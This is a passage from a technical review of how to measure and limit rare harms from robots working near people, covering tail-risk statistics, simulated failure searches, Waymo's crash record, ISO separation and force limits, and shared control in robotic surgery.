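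All these figures assume that cycles are independent, but cycles with the same worker often aren't. Suppose the robot hits only 5 percent of workers, and hits them in 10 percent of their cycles. The overall collision rate is still 0.5 percent, but a study with ten workers would have a 60 percent chance of including none of the workers the robot hits, however many cycles each worker completed.

### Estimating the tail from a sample

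The largest cost in a test can be well below the worst case. In most tests of 100 cycles at the bench, the largest cost would be 15, although the true maximum is 100. The largest cost does, however, provide a limit on a quantile. If 598 cycles never cost more than 15, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that at least 99.5 percent of all cycles cost no more than 15. The test provides no information about how bad the remaining 0.5 percent could be.

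CVaR, the average cost in the worst share of outcomes, is also hard to estimate because it uses only a small part of the data. In 100 cycles, the worst 5 percent are five cycles. The true CVaR at the bench is 23.5, but the estimate is 15 if none of the five is a collision, 32 if one is and 49 if two are. Any single test of this size is therefore off by at least 8.5. With 1,000 cycles, the standard error is still about 3.8.

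The estimate is even less reliable when the rare loss is very large. If a collision caused a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, the true CVaR would be about 1,014, but 61 percent of tests with 100 cycles would still give an estimate of 15. Setting an upper limit on CVaR therefore requires both data and an assumption about the largest possible loss.

Simulation makes large samples practical. In *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Silano, Afifi and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone that brings tools to someone working on a power line. The drone's path must follow rules such as avoiding obstacles, never approaching the worker from behind, and waiting in the worker's view before coming closer. A *robustness score* measures the margin by which the path meets the rules, and is positive if the path satisfies all of them.

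The researchers planned one path and then tested how well it would perform if the worker stood somewhere other than expected. They used four levels of uncertainty, with standard deviations from about 0.35 to 0.87 metres in each horizontal direction, and drew 15,000 positions at each level. They reported lower and upper bounds for value at risk and CVaR at three risk levels. This is a good format, and few studies of robots near people use anything like it.

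The bounds come from a formula for how far an observed distribution can be from the true one. With $K$ samples and confidence $1-\delta$, the observed share of outcomes below any given value is wrong by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2K}}.$$

For 15,000 samples and 99 percent confidence, the error is up to 1.3 percentage points. So even this many samples can't give an upper bound for quantiles above about the 98.7th percentile, unless the outcomes have a known maximum. For 100 trials and 95 percent confidence, the error is up to 13.6 points. The formula is conservative because it covers every quantile at once.

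The published numbers don't describe the tail. Value at risk and CVaR are designed for costs, where high values are bad, but a high robustness score is good. By Silano and colleagues' formula, value at risk at 0.80 is the score that 80 percent of positions do not exceed, but they interpret it as a score that 80 percent of positions reach. CVaR must also, by definition, be at least as high as value at risk, yet the CVaR figures are all below 0.05 and the values at risk are all above 0.95. Each CVaR figure is 1 minus one of the value-at-risk figures. The results for the two highest levels of uncertainty are identical.

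Reversing the sign of the score before calculating the measures would fix the first problem. The share of positions with a score of zero or less would be even easier to interpret, because it is the probability that the path breaks a rule. Both results would still depend on assuming bell curves and a worker who stands still throughout the flight.

### Searching for failures

Researchers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to occur. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues did this in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023) for a robot arm that stamps packages while a person labels them. The robot infers which package the person is reaching for and goes to a different one. It uses a version of the planning method that had no collisions in the earlier study where people shared a workspace with a physical robot.

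Each scenario is a layout of three packages, and the search looks for layouts that make the task take as long as possible. It divides scenarios into the cells of a grid and keeps the slowest one in each cell, to avoid finding the same failure repeatedly. In one version, the grid's two axes are the smallest distance between packages and the highest probability that the robot gives to a wrong goal at any point. Researchers call this kind of search *quality diversity*.

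Each simulation of the task takes a couple of minutes, so the search uses a neural network, the *surrogate*, to avoid running most of them:

1. The surrogate predicts which parts of the workspace the person and the robot will occupy, and from that how badly the task will go.
2. The search uses these predictions to fill a provisional grid with layouts that look bad in different ways.
3. Another program corrects impossible layouts, moving the packages as little as it can.
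4. The full simulation runs a selection of the corrected layouts. The slowest go into the final grid, and all the results go into the surrogate's training data.

The cycle then repeats. At first the search mostly finds layouts that the surrogate wrongly predicts will be slow, but simulating those layouts provides the data needed to correct these errors.

In one of the failures it found, the robot had two packages left and was closer to one than the other. It predicted that the person was more likely to want a different package, so it set off for the closer one. The person was going there too. By the time the robot corrected its prediction, it had to travel all the way back to its other package. Better or faster inference of the person's goal would have helped.

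In another scenario, the robot never gave a wrong goal a probability above 0.3, but the task still went badly. The packages were placed so that a straight path between the two work areas brought the arm close to hitting itself or reaching its joint limits. It had to stop, replan and change posture before continuing. An engineer who tested only the accuracy of the inference would have missed this failure. The search also exposed bugs in the simulation. For example, the simulated arm couldn't reach some packages that the real arm could.

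Bhatt and colleagues reproduced four of the scenarios with a physical arm and a person who copied the simulated movements, which shows that the failures were not just errors in the simulation. The failures were delays, because the search maximised completion time. Finding collisions would require a search that maximised something else, such as the speed of contact.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar search to large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The search varies 25 numbers, including the positions of objects, the camera and the light. Its grid is based on the model's internal activity when it first processes a scene, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance which differences between scenes matter. Retraining the models on their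 own successful attempts at the difficult scenes made them more reliable in new difficult scenes than retraining with simpler searches did.

The new method is less suitable for finding the worst outcomes. It runs each scene four times and gives a score of zero to any scene where all four runs fail, because such a scene has no successful attempt to learn from. Four runs are also too few to find rare failures reliably, since a failure with a 0.5 percent chance of occurring in each run would appear only about 2 percent of the time. The scenes contain no people, so the search cannot find failures that depend on how someone reacts.

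This kind of search cannot determine how often a failure will happen. It selects scenarios because they go badly, so the share of failures among them reflects how well the search works. At the bench, a search would soon find the case where the worker starts left on the way to bin B, whether that happened on one cycle in 40 or one in a million. Bhatt and colleagues similarly note that their results show only that the failures occur if people act in a certain way.

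A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety. In a second task, where a person steered the arm with a joystick, Bhatt and colleagues' method found failures even when the person steered almost perfectly and the objects were far apart. An older search algorithm found none under those conditions.

### A record of 271 million miles

Few robots that operate near people have been used enough for anyone to measure rare losses directly. Driverless taxis are the main exception. Waymo, which runs them in several US cities, publishes its crash record and driverless mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

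These figures imply about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, so chance can't explain the difference. For crashes with a serious injury or death, they imply about three instead of 58. That is strong evidence of a reduction, but three crashes are too few to compare types of road or situation. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes alone. By the rule of three, even 271 million miles without a particular kind of crash would show only that such crashes happen less than about once in 90 million miles.

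Independent evidence also supports the overall result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 81 percent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The comparison isn't perfect, because half of Waymo's crashes in that study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent for human drivers, as Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers.

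The 82 percent is an average over very different situations. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The reduction was 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

Waymo's cars had a serious problem on freeways. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen cases in which its cars entered closed work zones. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the service returned in July. On November 5, three cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles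 that were slowing traffic.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It said the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May.

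Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the construction closure and that the cars didn't hit anything, so the incident would not have changed the injury rate even if the comparison had included freeways. A car can be much safer than a human driver on an average mile and still handle one uncommon situation badly. Road workers are the most exposed to that failure and get little of the benefit of safer driving elsewhere. Estimating their risk would require knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly and how many they entered.

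### Turning a failure into a rate

A search, a record of ordinary use and a controlled trial can each supply a different part of that estimate. At the bench before the engineer moved the fixture, a search would find that the robot hits workers who start to the left when reaching for bin B. Recordings of ordinary work would show that 5 percent of reaches go to B and that half of those start to the left. Repeated trials of that movement, with a padded dummy in place of the worker's arm, would show that the robot hits it every time. The estimated collision rate is therefore $0.05\times0.5\times1$, or 2.5 percent of cycles.

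Searching for failures is much faster than waiting for collisions, but it counts only the failures it finds, so the total is a minimum. A long record of use can reveal failures the search missed, if it also includes events that caused no harm, such as a car entering a closed lane.

### What to report beside the mean

The most useful addition to a mean is a separate result for each thing the person might be doing. *HRIBench* (2026), a set of tests for robots that work with people, found different problems in different situations. When the person was giving instructions, robots often misread the signal or started before it was finished. When the person was helping to move an object, robots often moved too early or too late. When the person interrupted the task, robots often carried on with the original plan and came dangerously close. A single success rate would combine these problems, and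 it could miss them when the robot still completed its task.

Suppose the engineer has moved the fixture and now tests 100 reaches for each bin. The robot hits the padded dummy in 10 of the reaches for B, and the layout rules out a collision in reaches for A. The engineer weights the results by how common each bin is and gets the following report.

| Result | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
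| Mean cost | 11.15 | 10.8 to 11.5 |
| Collisions when the worker wants B | 10 percent | 4.9 to 17.6 percent |
| Collisions over all cycles | 0.5 percent | 0.25 to 0.88 percent |
| 99th percentile of cost | 15 | 15 |
| 99.9th percentile of cost | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR, 5 percent | 23.5 | 19.2 to 30.0 |

An ordinary test would need about 2,000 cycles to produce ten collisions. The collisions would not show up in the 99th percentile alone, so a study should report more than one high quantile. The intervals assume that exactly 5 percent of reaches are for B, with no uncertainty in that share. If the share were 10 percent, the overall collision rate would double.

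The number of people matters as much as the number of trials, so a study should report both, along with the worst result for any one person. It should also include in its results the trials that ended in a collision or in which someone didn't follow the instructions, or at least report them separately.

A report on a search for failures should state which loss the search was meant to maximise, what it could vary, how the simulated person could behave and how many simulations it ran. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a search that found no collisions tested thousands of sudden changes of direction or only moved the packages around.

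## Shared manufacturing

A factory that installed the arm at the bench could not choose the fast plan just because it had the lowest mean cost. Safety standards limit what an industrial robot may do near a person, and these limits come from worst-case calculations.

ISO 10218-2 is the main international standard for robot workplaces. A new edition was published in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). It covers industrial robots and excludes medical ones. The 2011 edition listed four ways for people and robots to share a space but gave few details. A separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, provided those details in 2016. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) describes how the new edition incorporated that specification and made much of it binding.

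Two of the four methods let the robot keep working by itself while someone is nearby. *Speed and separation monitoring* keeps the robot far enough away to stop before it touches anyone. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but limits how hard it can be. In the third method, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space, and in the fourth, the person guides it by hand.

### The protective distance

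Speed and separation monitoring requires a minimum gap between the person and the robot, the *protective separation distance*. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from the 2016 specification:

$$S_p=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r.$$

- $S_h$ is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and stops.
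- $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking.
- $C$ is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the robot takes $T_r$ seconds to react and $T_s$ to stop, a person approaching at speed $v_h$ covers $v_h(T_r+T_s)$. The 2016 specification sets $v_h$ at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, when the system does not track the person's speed. Papers published since the revision still use this value, including *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) and *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026). ISO 13855, a standard on where to place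 safety sensors, uses 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026).

Suppose the arm at the bench moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3, covering 0.15 metres as it brakes. The last three terms of the formula add up to 0.2 metres. The protective distance is then

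$$1.6\times0.4+0.10+0.15+0.20=1.09\text{ metres}.$$

With the speed for a reaching hand, it would be 1.25 metres.

The calculation assumes the worst case over the person's actions, which is that they walk straight at the robot at full speed, whatever they are trying to do. An arm that predicts with 95 percent confidence that the worker's goal is bin A therefore has to keep the same distance as an arm with no information about the worker.

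Like other worst-case guarantees, this one depends on its bounds. Someone who runs or falls towards the arm can move faster than 1.6 metres per second. The robot's stopping time must also be known, which is difficult for a walking humanoid because it depends on the robot's balance and where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore bases its distance on the longest stopping time measured and does not present the result as certified.

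A controller can also use the formula in reverse, to find the highest speed allowed at the current distance $S$. If the robot brakes at a constant rate $a$, and $C$ now stands for all the allowances together, the highest speed towards the person is

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{v_h^2+(aT_r)^2+2a(S-C)}-aT_r-v_h.$$

At the bench, the arm may move at 1 metre per second when the worker is 1.09 metres away and at 0.45 metres per second when the worker is 0.65 metres away. It must stop when the worker is 0.36 metres away. Partners at the same bench are often closer than that, so the arm would spend much of its time moving slowly or standing still.

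If the robot predicts that the worker will approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second, the protective distance falls to 0.65 metres, and the arm can keep moving at full speed much closer to the worker. But if the worker approaches at 1.6 metres per second, that distance is 0.44 metres too short. Even if the position measurements are exact and the allowances are not needed, the arm and the worker would collide after about 0.27 seconds, with the arm still moving at nearly half its full speed.

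### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting restricts how severe a collision can be. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes it as a limit on the energy that a moving robot may transfer to a person. The limit depends on which part of the body the robot could hit.

The calculation treats the body part as a spring with stiffness $k$ that can take a force of at most $F_{\max}$. If $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, the highest permitted speed of impact is

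$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r}+\frac{1}{m_h}}.$$

For example, with a force limit of 300 newtons, a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, a robot with an effective mass of 6 kilograms and a forearm of 2 kilograms, the speed limit is about 1.2 metres per second. A forearm pinned against the bench cannot recoil, so it behaves like a very large mass, and the limit falls to about 0.6 metres per second.

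The standard makes the same distinction between a blow the body can recoil from and contact that traps it. It sets limits on force and pressure for 29 regions of the body, based on pain thresholds. Hartmann and colleagues note that the table of limits is formally only informative, but the main text refers to it, and the company installing the robot must now measure the forces and pressures of possible contacts.

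In the running example, separation monitoring replaces the collision with a delay, while force limiting allows the collision but lowers its cost below 100. Unlike a chance constraint on contact, force limiting accounts for the severity of contact, but it does not limit how often the arm may bump into someone.

The shape of the tool matters too, because a sharp edge concentrates the force on a small area. The standard's measures for reducing contact risk include rounding edges and using larger or softer surfaces. For faster work, Hartmann and colleagues expect that separation monitoring or ordinary physical separation will often remain the better choice.

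### Saving time without changing the limit

Factories often apply these rules more crudely than the formulas require. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that factories typically set one constant robot speed, low enough for the most restrictive collision possible at that workplace. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) reports that many others use fixed zones or a sensor that detects only whether someone is present. The resulting slowdowns also make job times hard to predict. In a survey of German companies that install robots, cited by Bajrami and colleagues, 75 percent said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots.

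Bajrami and colleagues looked for a better zone size by recording where people walked. Fewer passers-by enter a smaller zone and stop the robot, but the robot must then move more slowly or brake harder. At the bench, cutting the protective distance by 17 percent would lower the arm's permitted speed from 1 to about 0.78 metres per second.

A camera recorded people's positions over several shifts, and software replayed those movements against a list of possible zones. For each zone, the software counted the stops that would have occurred and added the time lost to slower movement. Every zone on the list still satisfied the distance formula, assuming a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second.

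For one of the two factory cells in the study, the method recommended reducing the distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by 9 percent on average across the two cells. The camera never controlled the robot, and a safety engineer had to review each recommendation, so a tracking error could lead to a poor recommendation but not weaken the existing protection. The evidence comes from only two companies and consists of average productivity and counts of stops. Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit more companies, and those that took part were reluctant to change an approved safety design because that requires a new risk assessment.

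A robot can also avoid slowdowns by choosing a different task. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) tested this with a robot arm that placed small items in one of four boxes while a person packed and inspected them. A safety system reduced the arm's speed in steps as the person came closer. They trained a neural network on about 90 minutes of recorded work to predict how much the arm would slow down on the way to each box. The robot then chose the box with the smallest predicted slowdown.

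When full boxes were replaced at once, the robot's mean time per task was 18.6 seconds, compared with 24.7 when it chose boxes at random. The standard deviation fell from 6.6 to 1.7 seconds, so very slow tasks probably became rarer too. Choosing the box furthest from the person's current position hardly helped, with a mean of 24.5 seconds, because the person moved so much.

Mistakes in the prediction only made the work slower, because the safety system worked as before. In a simulation, Faroni and colleagues trained the network on the wrong safety settings. The mean time rose from 17.7 seconds to 18.7 or 19.3, depending on the error, still below the 20.1 seconds for random choice. The experiment with a real person did not test whether the robot could infer the person's objective, because the person pressed a button at the start of each operation to tell the robot what they were doing.

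### Faster work and larger distances

Planning the whole job in advance can also save time. *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* describes a method that learns, for each pair of tasks, how much longer the robot takes to do one while the person does the other. A planner then assigns and schedules the tasks so that those that interfere with each other don't overlap.

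Fifteen people took apart electronic waste beside a robot, carrying out five plans from each of four planners. One planner ignored interference between tasks, and another kept the robot and the person from doing neighbouring tasks at the same time. The other two used the learned estimates, one in full and one in a simplified form that was quicker to compute. The last column of the table comes from a separate simulation, in which the robot's speed limit changed continuously with distance.

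| Planner | Mean completion time | Measured distances under 0.4 m | Smallest distance in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores interference | 181.2 s | 15.95 percent | 0.07 m |
| Keeps neighbouring tasks apart | 173.5 s | 6.75 percent | 0.30 m |
| Learned estimates, simplified | 161.5 s | 0.90 percent | 0.93 m |
| Learned estimates, full | 154.6 s | 0.85 percent | 0.41 m |

The learned planners improved both the average time and the distribution of distances, so there was no trade-off between speed and separation here. The full planner was faster on average, but the simplified one kept a larger minimum distance in the simulation. However, the minimum is a noisy measure because it depends on a single value, and the camera's tracking errors were about as frequent as the remaining distances under 0.4 metres.

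A person may walk up to a robot that has already stopped, so a small distance between them does not necessarily breach the safety rule. A study would also have to report the robot's speed during close approaches to show how dangerous they were.

Robots can also plan paths that stay away from people. Bajrami and colleagues cite Lasota and Shah's 2015 work as an early example of such planning.

### When the robot does not know the worker's goal

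*Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) tests a planner for a robot that doesn't know its co-worker's preferences. In a small grid world, a person and a robot had to repair two broken devices together, and the robot had to service a third alone. The person might prefer to start with the device on the left or the one on the right, and the robot initially assigned these equal probability.

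To plan for either preference, the robot needs a model of how the person will act, but the person's actions depend on what the robot does. You and colleagues address this by first solving the task as if the person controlled both partners. They keep only the person's part of the solution and make it less predictable, so that the modelled person sometimes chooses a slightly worse action. The robot plans for the highest average reward over the resulting range of behaviour, so "robust" in the title refers to handling varied behaviour rather than guarding against the worst case.

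Ten people then played the task as a computer game, with eight rounds for each of three versions of the robot. The version that expected people to choose only the best actions succeeded in 16 percent of rounds. A common mistake was forgetting to pick up a spare part, and when the person went back for it, this robot could get stuck repeating the same actions. The version that expected moderate variation in people's actions succeeded in 81 percent of rounds, and the version that expected high variation succeeded in 75 percent.

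With simulated partners, the last two switched order, at 79 and 87 percent. The more successful robot had an advantage because these partners had the same high level of randomness that its model assumed. With real people, the difference between 81 and 75 percent is only about five rounds out of 80, which is weak evidence that moderate variation is the better assumption.

The results show that a robot needs to expect mistakes, but they provide little evidence about rare harm. You and colleagues measured average reward and success rates, and the worst outcome was an unfinished game. A robot that waited in the wrong corner and one that blocked the person's way would both have failed the round.

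### Shortening the distance

The methods of Bajrami and of Faroni and their colleagues leave the safety limit alone. But the 2016 specification also allows a robot to calculate the protective distance from the person's actual speed instead of the constant 1.6 metres per second. In that case,

$$S_h=\int_{t_0}^{t_0+T_r+T_s}v_h(t)\,dt,$$

where $t_0$ is the present. The integral covers the time the robot will need to react and stop, so it always requires a prediction. Using the person's current speed amounts to predicting that they will not speed up in the next 0.4 seconds.

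Parma and colleagues use the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict how close the robot and the person would get if the robot began stopping now. A safety filter keeps that predicted gap above a minimum. With their settings, a robot approaching at 1 metre per second would need a gap of 1.48 metres under the standard rule, but only 0.60 metres from someone standing still.

Three controllers each ran in simulation for 15,000 seconds with the same recorded human movements. With standard monitoring, the robot completed 41 laps of its pick-and-place route and averaged 15 percent of its planned speed. The first new controller, which could leave the planned path freely, completed 994 laps but reached 63 percent of the points along the path and strayed into the worker's space. The second new controller, which had to stay close to the path, completed 789 laps and reached 93 percent of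 the points.

The second controller deviated from the path by a mean of 1.4 centimetres, 63 percent less than the first controller's 3.8. This measures precision, not safety, and compares only the two new controllers. Standard monitoring never leaves the path. The large gain in laps is more relevant to a factory, but it also comes from a simulation in which the person could not react to the robot.

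In a test on a physical arm with live tracking, the arm was sometimes still moving towards the person even though the predicted gap had fallen below the minimum. Parma and colleagues explain that the person's motion changed faster than the arm could reverse, and suggest a larger allowance. Their summary figures are totals and averages, so they do not show how often this happened or how small the gap became.

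Such a failure could occur if a person standing still 0.60 metres from the robot suddenly starts towards it, accelerating at 3 metres per second squared. The robot needs 0.55 seconds to react and stop, and in that time the person covers about 0.45 metres. The method allows for only 0.25 metres, so a robot that only braked would hit the person. This controller can also back away, which might prevent some of these collisions.

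One compromise is to use the person's measured speed but assume that they accelerate towards the robot as hard as they can. At the bench, a worker approaching at 0.5 metres per second who could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared would cover about 0.44 metres while the arm reacted and stopped. The protective distance would be 0.89 metres, compared with 1.09 metres under the constant speed and 0.65 metres if the worker never sped up. The 0.89-metre distance depends on a physical limit that engineers can measure, not on a guess about where the worker is going.

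Some proposals rely on much more uncertain judgements. Himmelsbach and colleagues suggest a shorter protective distance when the approaching object is a machine, such as a driverless cart, because a collision would cost only money. They use thermal cameras to tell people from machines, but clothing, helmets and masks hide body heat. Mistaking a person for a cart is also far more serious than mistaking a cart for a person, so overall accuracy would be a poor measure of such a system.

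*Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (Yusuf, Nasir and Khan, 2026) describes three circles around a worker. The smallest covers the space needed for the current task, the next covers the reach of outstretched arms, and the largest covers a fall. The robot chooses between them using a model of the person's behaviour that includes mood and motivation. The largest circle leaves the robot little room to work, but it is hard to see how the robot could tell from a worker's goals or mood that they are about to trip.

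Designers sometimes lower the assumed speed without using any prediction. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 metres per second, half the usual figure, because its workspace is small. With that robot's short reaction and stopping times, this shortens the protective distance by 0.18 metres. The study reports the average time the robot spent inside that distance across its experiments. This measures breaches of the limit directly, but the closest approach and the robot's speed at that moment would be more informative about the worst outcomes.

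### What the choice means at the bench

The running example shows the difference between the two uses of inference. Suppose separation monitoring slows the arm on its fast route, which raises the cost from 10 to 12 when the worker wants bin A. When the worker wants bin B, the arm stops in time, which lowers the cost from 100 to 30. The cautious route still costs 15.

The arm can use its reading of the worker's hand only to choose a route, leaving the protective distance unchanged, or it can also shorten the distance after an A reading, which restores the original costs of 10 and 100. The table compares these options when the readings are 90 percent accurate for both bins, and when the arm misreads half of the reaches for B, as it did before the engineer moved the fixture.

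| Use of the reading | Mean cost, accurate readings | Mean cost, half of B misread | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, always takes the fast route | 12.90 | 12.90 | None |
| Chooses the route | 12.51 | 12.81 | None |
| Chooses the route and shortens the distance | 11.15 | 12.85 | 0.5 or 2.5 percent of cycles |

With accurate readings, shortening the distance saves another 1.36 per cycle but causes collisions in 0.5 percent of cycles. When the robot misreads the workers, the saving disappears and the collision rate rises to 2.5 percent. If the reading affects only the route, the robot loses 0.3 per cycle to the same error and nobody is hurt. These results hold only while the worker moves no faster than the protective distance allows for.

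Inference is therefore much easier to justify for choosing routes and tasks than for setting the limit. A factory could still use inference to set the limit if the predictions were reliable enough, but they would then be part of the safety system. The 2025 standard sets minimum reliability levels for safety functions, and Bajrami and colleagues expect that making their own camera system safety-rated would be considerably harder than using it for advice.

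Showing with 95 percent confidence that workers exceed their predicted speed in fewer than one approach in 10,000 would also take a lot of testing. By the rule of three, it would require about 30,000 independent approaches in which no worker exceeded the predicted speed. Those approaches would have to include workers who trip, change their minds or reach for something they have dropped.

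## Surgery

The protective distance that factories use has no equivalent inside a patient, because a surgical instrument has to touch tissue and often cut it. The same movement can treat or injure the patient, depending on what the surgeon is trying to do and exactly where the instrument is.

The robot also has to infer the surgeon's intentions, but it is the patient who is harmed if it gets them wrong. A patient under anaesthetic can't pull back as a worker can on seeing a robot arm approach, and the surgeon may be at a console, watching the instrument on a screen.

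Stopping can also cause harm. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, describe a heart or chest operation in which an electronic part failed and caused an error the robot could not recover from. The surgeon moved the camera by hand instead of switching to a non-robotic technique. The operation became very long, the patient lost the carbon dioxide that holds open a space for the instruments, and an injury followed. The failed part was one of several causes, along with poor training for such errors.

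At the bench, the original retreat plan always had a cost of 40. Suppose that in 5 percent of surgical cases the arm is holding a clamp on a blood vessel, and that withdrawing then has a cost of 300. The retreat plan's mean cost rises to 53 and its worst case to 300, while the fast plan's worst case is still 100. A minimax planner choosing between these two plans would now choose the fast one.

### What the robot has to infer

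In *teleoperation*, the surgeon moves hand controllers and the robot's instruments copy the movements. Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robots work this way. The robot only has to track the position of the surgeon's hands and doesn't have to infer the surgeon's intentions.

In *shared control*, the robot adds its own movements or forces to the surgeon's. It has to infer which step of the task the surgeon is on and where the instrument should go next. If it guesses wrong, it applies the wrong movement or force to the instrument inside the patient.

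A robotic assistant at the operating table fetches instruments, holds the camera or pulls tissue aside. It has to infer what the surgeon will need and when. Like the arm at the bench, it also has to predict where the surgeon's hands will be.

For an autonomous step, such as a single stitch, the surgeon sets the goal and supervises. The robot mainly has to judge whether the situation still resembles the ones it learned from. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained several models on expert demonstrations of needle insertion and measured uncertainty by how much the models disagreed. When the disagreement is high, the robot returns control to the surgeon. A safety filter also keeps the instrument within manually set boundaries to prevent movements such as pulling the needle out and tearing the wound.

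Empleo and colleagues tested this in a simulator, creating unfamiliar situations by dropping the needle and moving the camera. Returning control to the surgeon is a kind of retreat plan, and its risk depends on whether the surgeon is ready to take over in the middle of a stitch.

### Recognising the steps of a stitch

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing*, tested shared control on a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. Their system divides stitching into four gestures (positioning the needle, pushing it through the tissue, pulling it out and handing it to the other instrument) and puts everything else in a fifth category. A neural network classifies the gesture from the last three seconds of movement. To avoid reacting to brief errors, the system averages the network's recent probabilities and accepts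 a gesture only when the average exceeds 80 percent.

Each gesture gives the robot a target $\tau_r$ for the instrument. The system also predicts the target $\hat\tau_h$ that the user is steering towards, and combines the two:

$$\tau=\lambda\,\tau_r+(1-\lambda)\,\hat\tau_h.$$

The confidence $\lambda$ determines how much the robot helps. At $\lambda=0$ the instrument follows the user, and at $\lambda=1$ it follows the robot's own target. The system calculates it as

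$$\lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ grows whenever the camera can see at least one of two tracking markers, and $\beta$ grows whenever it can see neither. This is a Bayesian estimate of how reliable the camera tracking is. It contains no information about whether the robot has recognised the right gesture.

If $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the robot's target is 10 mm from the user's, the instrument heads for a point 8 mm from where the user wants it. This may help if the robot has recognised the gesture correctly. If it hasn't, the instrument is off course, and $\lambda$ keeps rising towards 1 for as long as a marker is visible, which pulls the instrument even closer to the wrong target.

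The harm from misreading a gesture depends on which gesture the robot mistakes for which. During a push, the robot limits sideways movement along the wound to avoid tearing it, and lets the user control depth. During a pull, it guides the instrument in all three directions towards the next entry point. A robot that mistook a push for a pull could drag on a needle still in the tissue, whereas one that mistook a push for "everything else" would only stop helping.

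In the main experiment, nine people each made four stitches in a sheet of silicone with ordinary teleoperation and four with the new system. Seven had no medical training, one was a fifth-year medical student and one was a neurosurgeon. None had used a surgical robot, so each first trained for eight 20-minute sessions. The researchers added a 50-millisecond delay and used a flat display, which made the task harder.

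| Measure | Novices, ordinary | Novices, shared | Neurosurgeon, ordinary | Neurosurgeon, shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needle angle error during the push | 28.8° | 7.3° | 34.5° | 2.2° |
| Mean time per stitch | 223 s | 156 s | 290 s | 218 s |
| Gestures recognised correctly | – | 65.5 percent | – | 67.2 percent |

The novices also felt that they performed better with less effort. Some of the improvement in needle angle probably came from a pedal that made the robot align the needle, a task that requires little inference.

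Recognition was much less accurate than the 81 percent measured on recorded data. The recordings all came from one very experienced user, and the participants moved more slowly and had their own styles. The network requires 80 percent confidence but was right only about two thirds of the time, so it may well be overconfident with new users.

The system still saved time on average, as the arm at the bench did when it misread half the reaches for bin B. Hu and colleagues argue that the controller can compensate for a less accurate network by adjusting $\lambda$. But the formula doesn't lower $\lambda$ when the network is wrong, so someone has to cap the robot's influence in advance. The researchers found that keeping $\lambda$ below 1 worked better.

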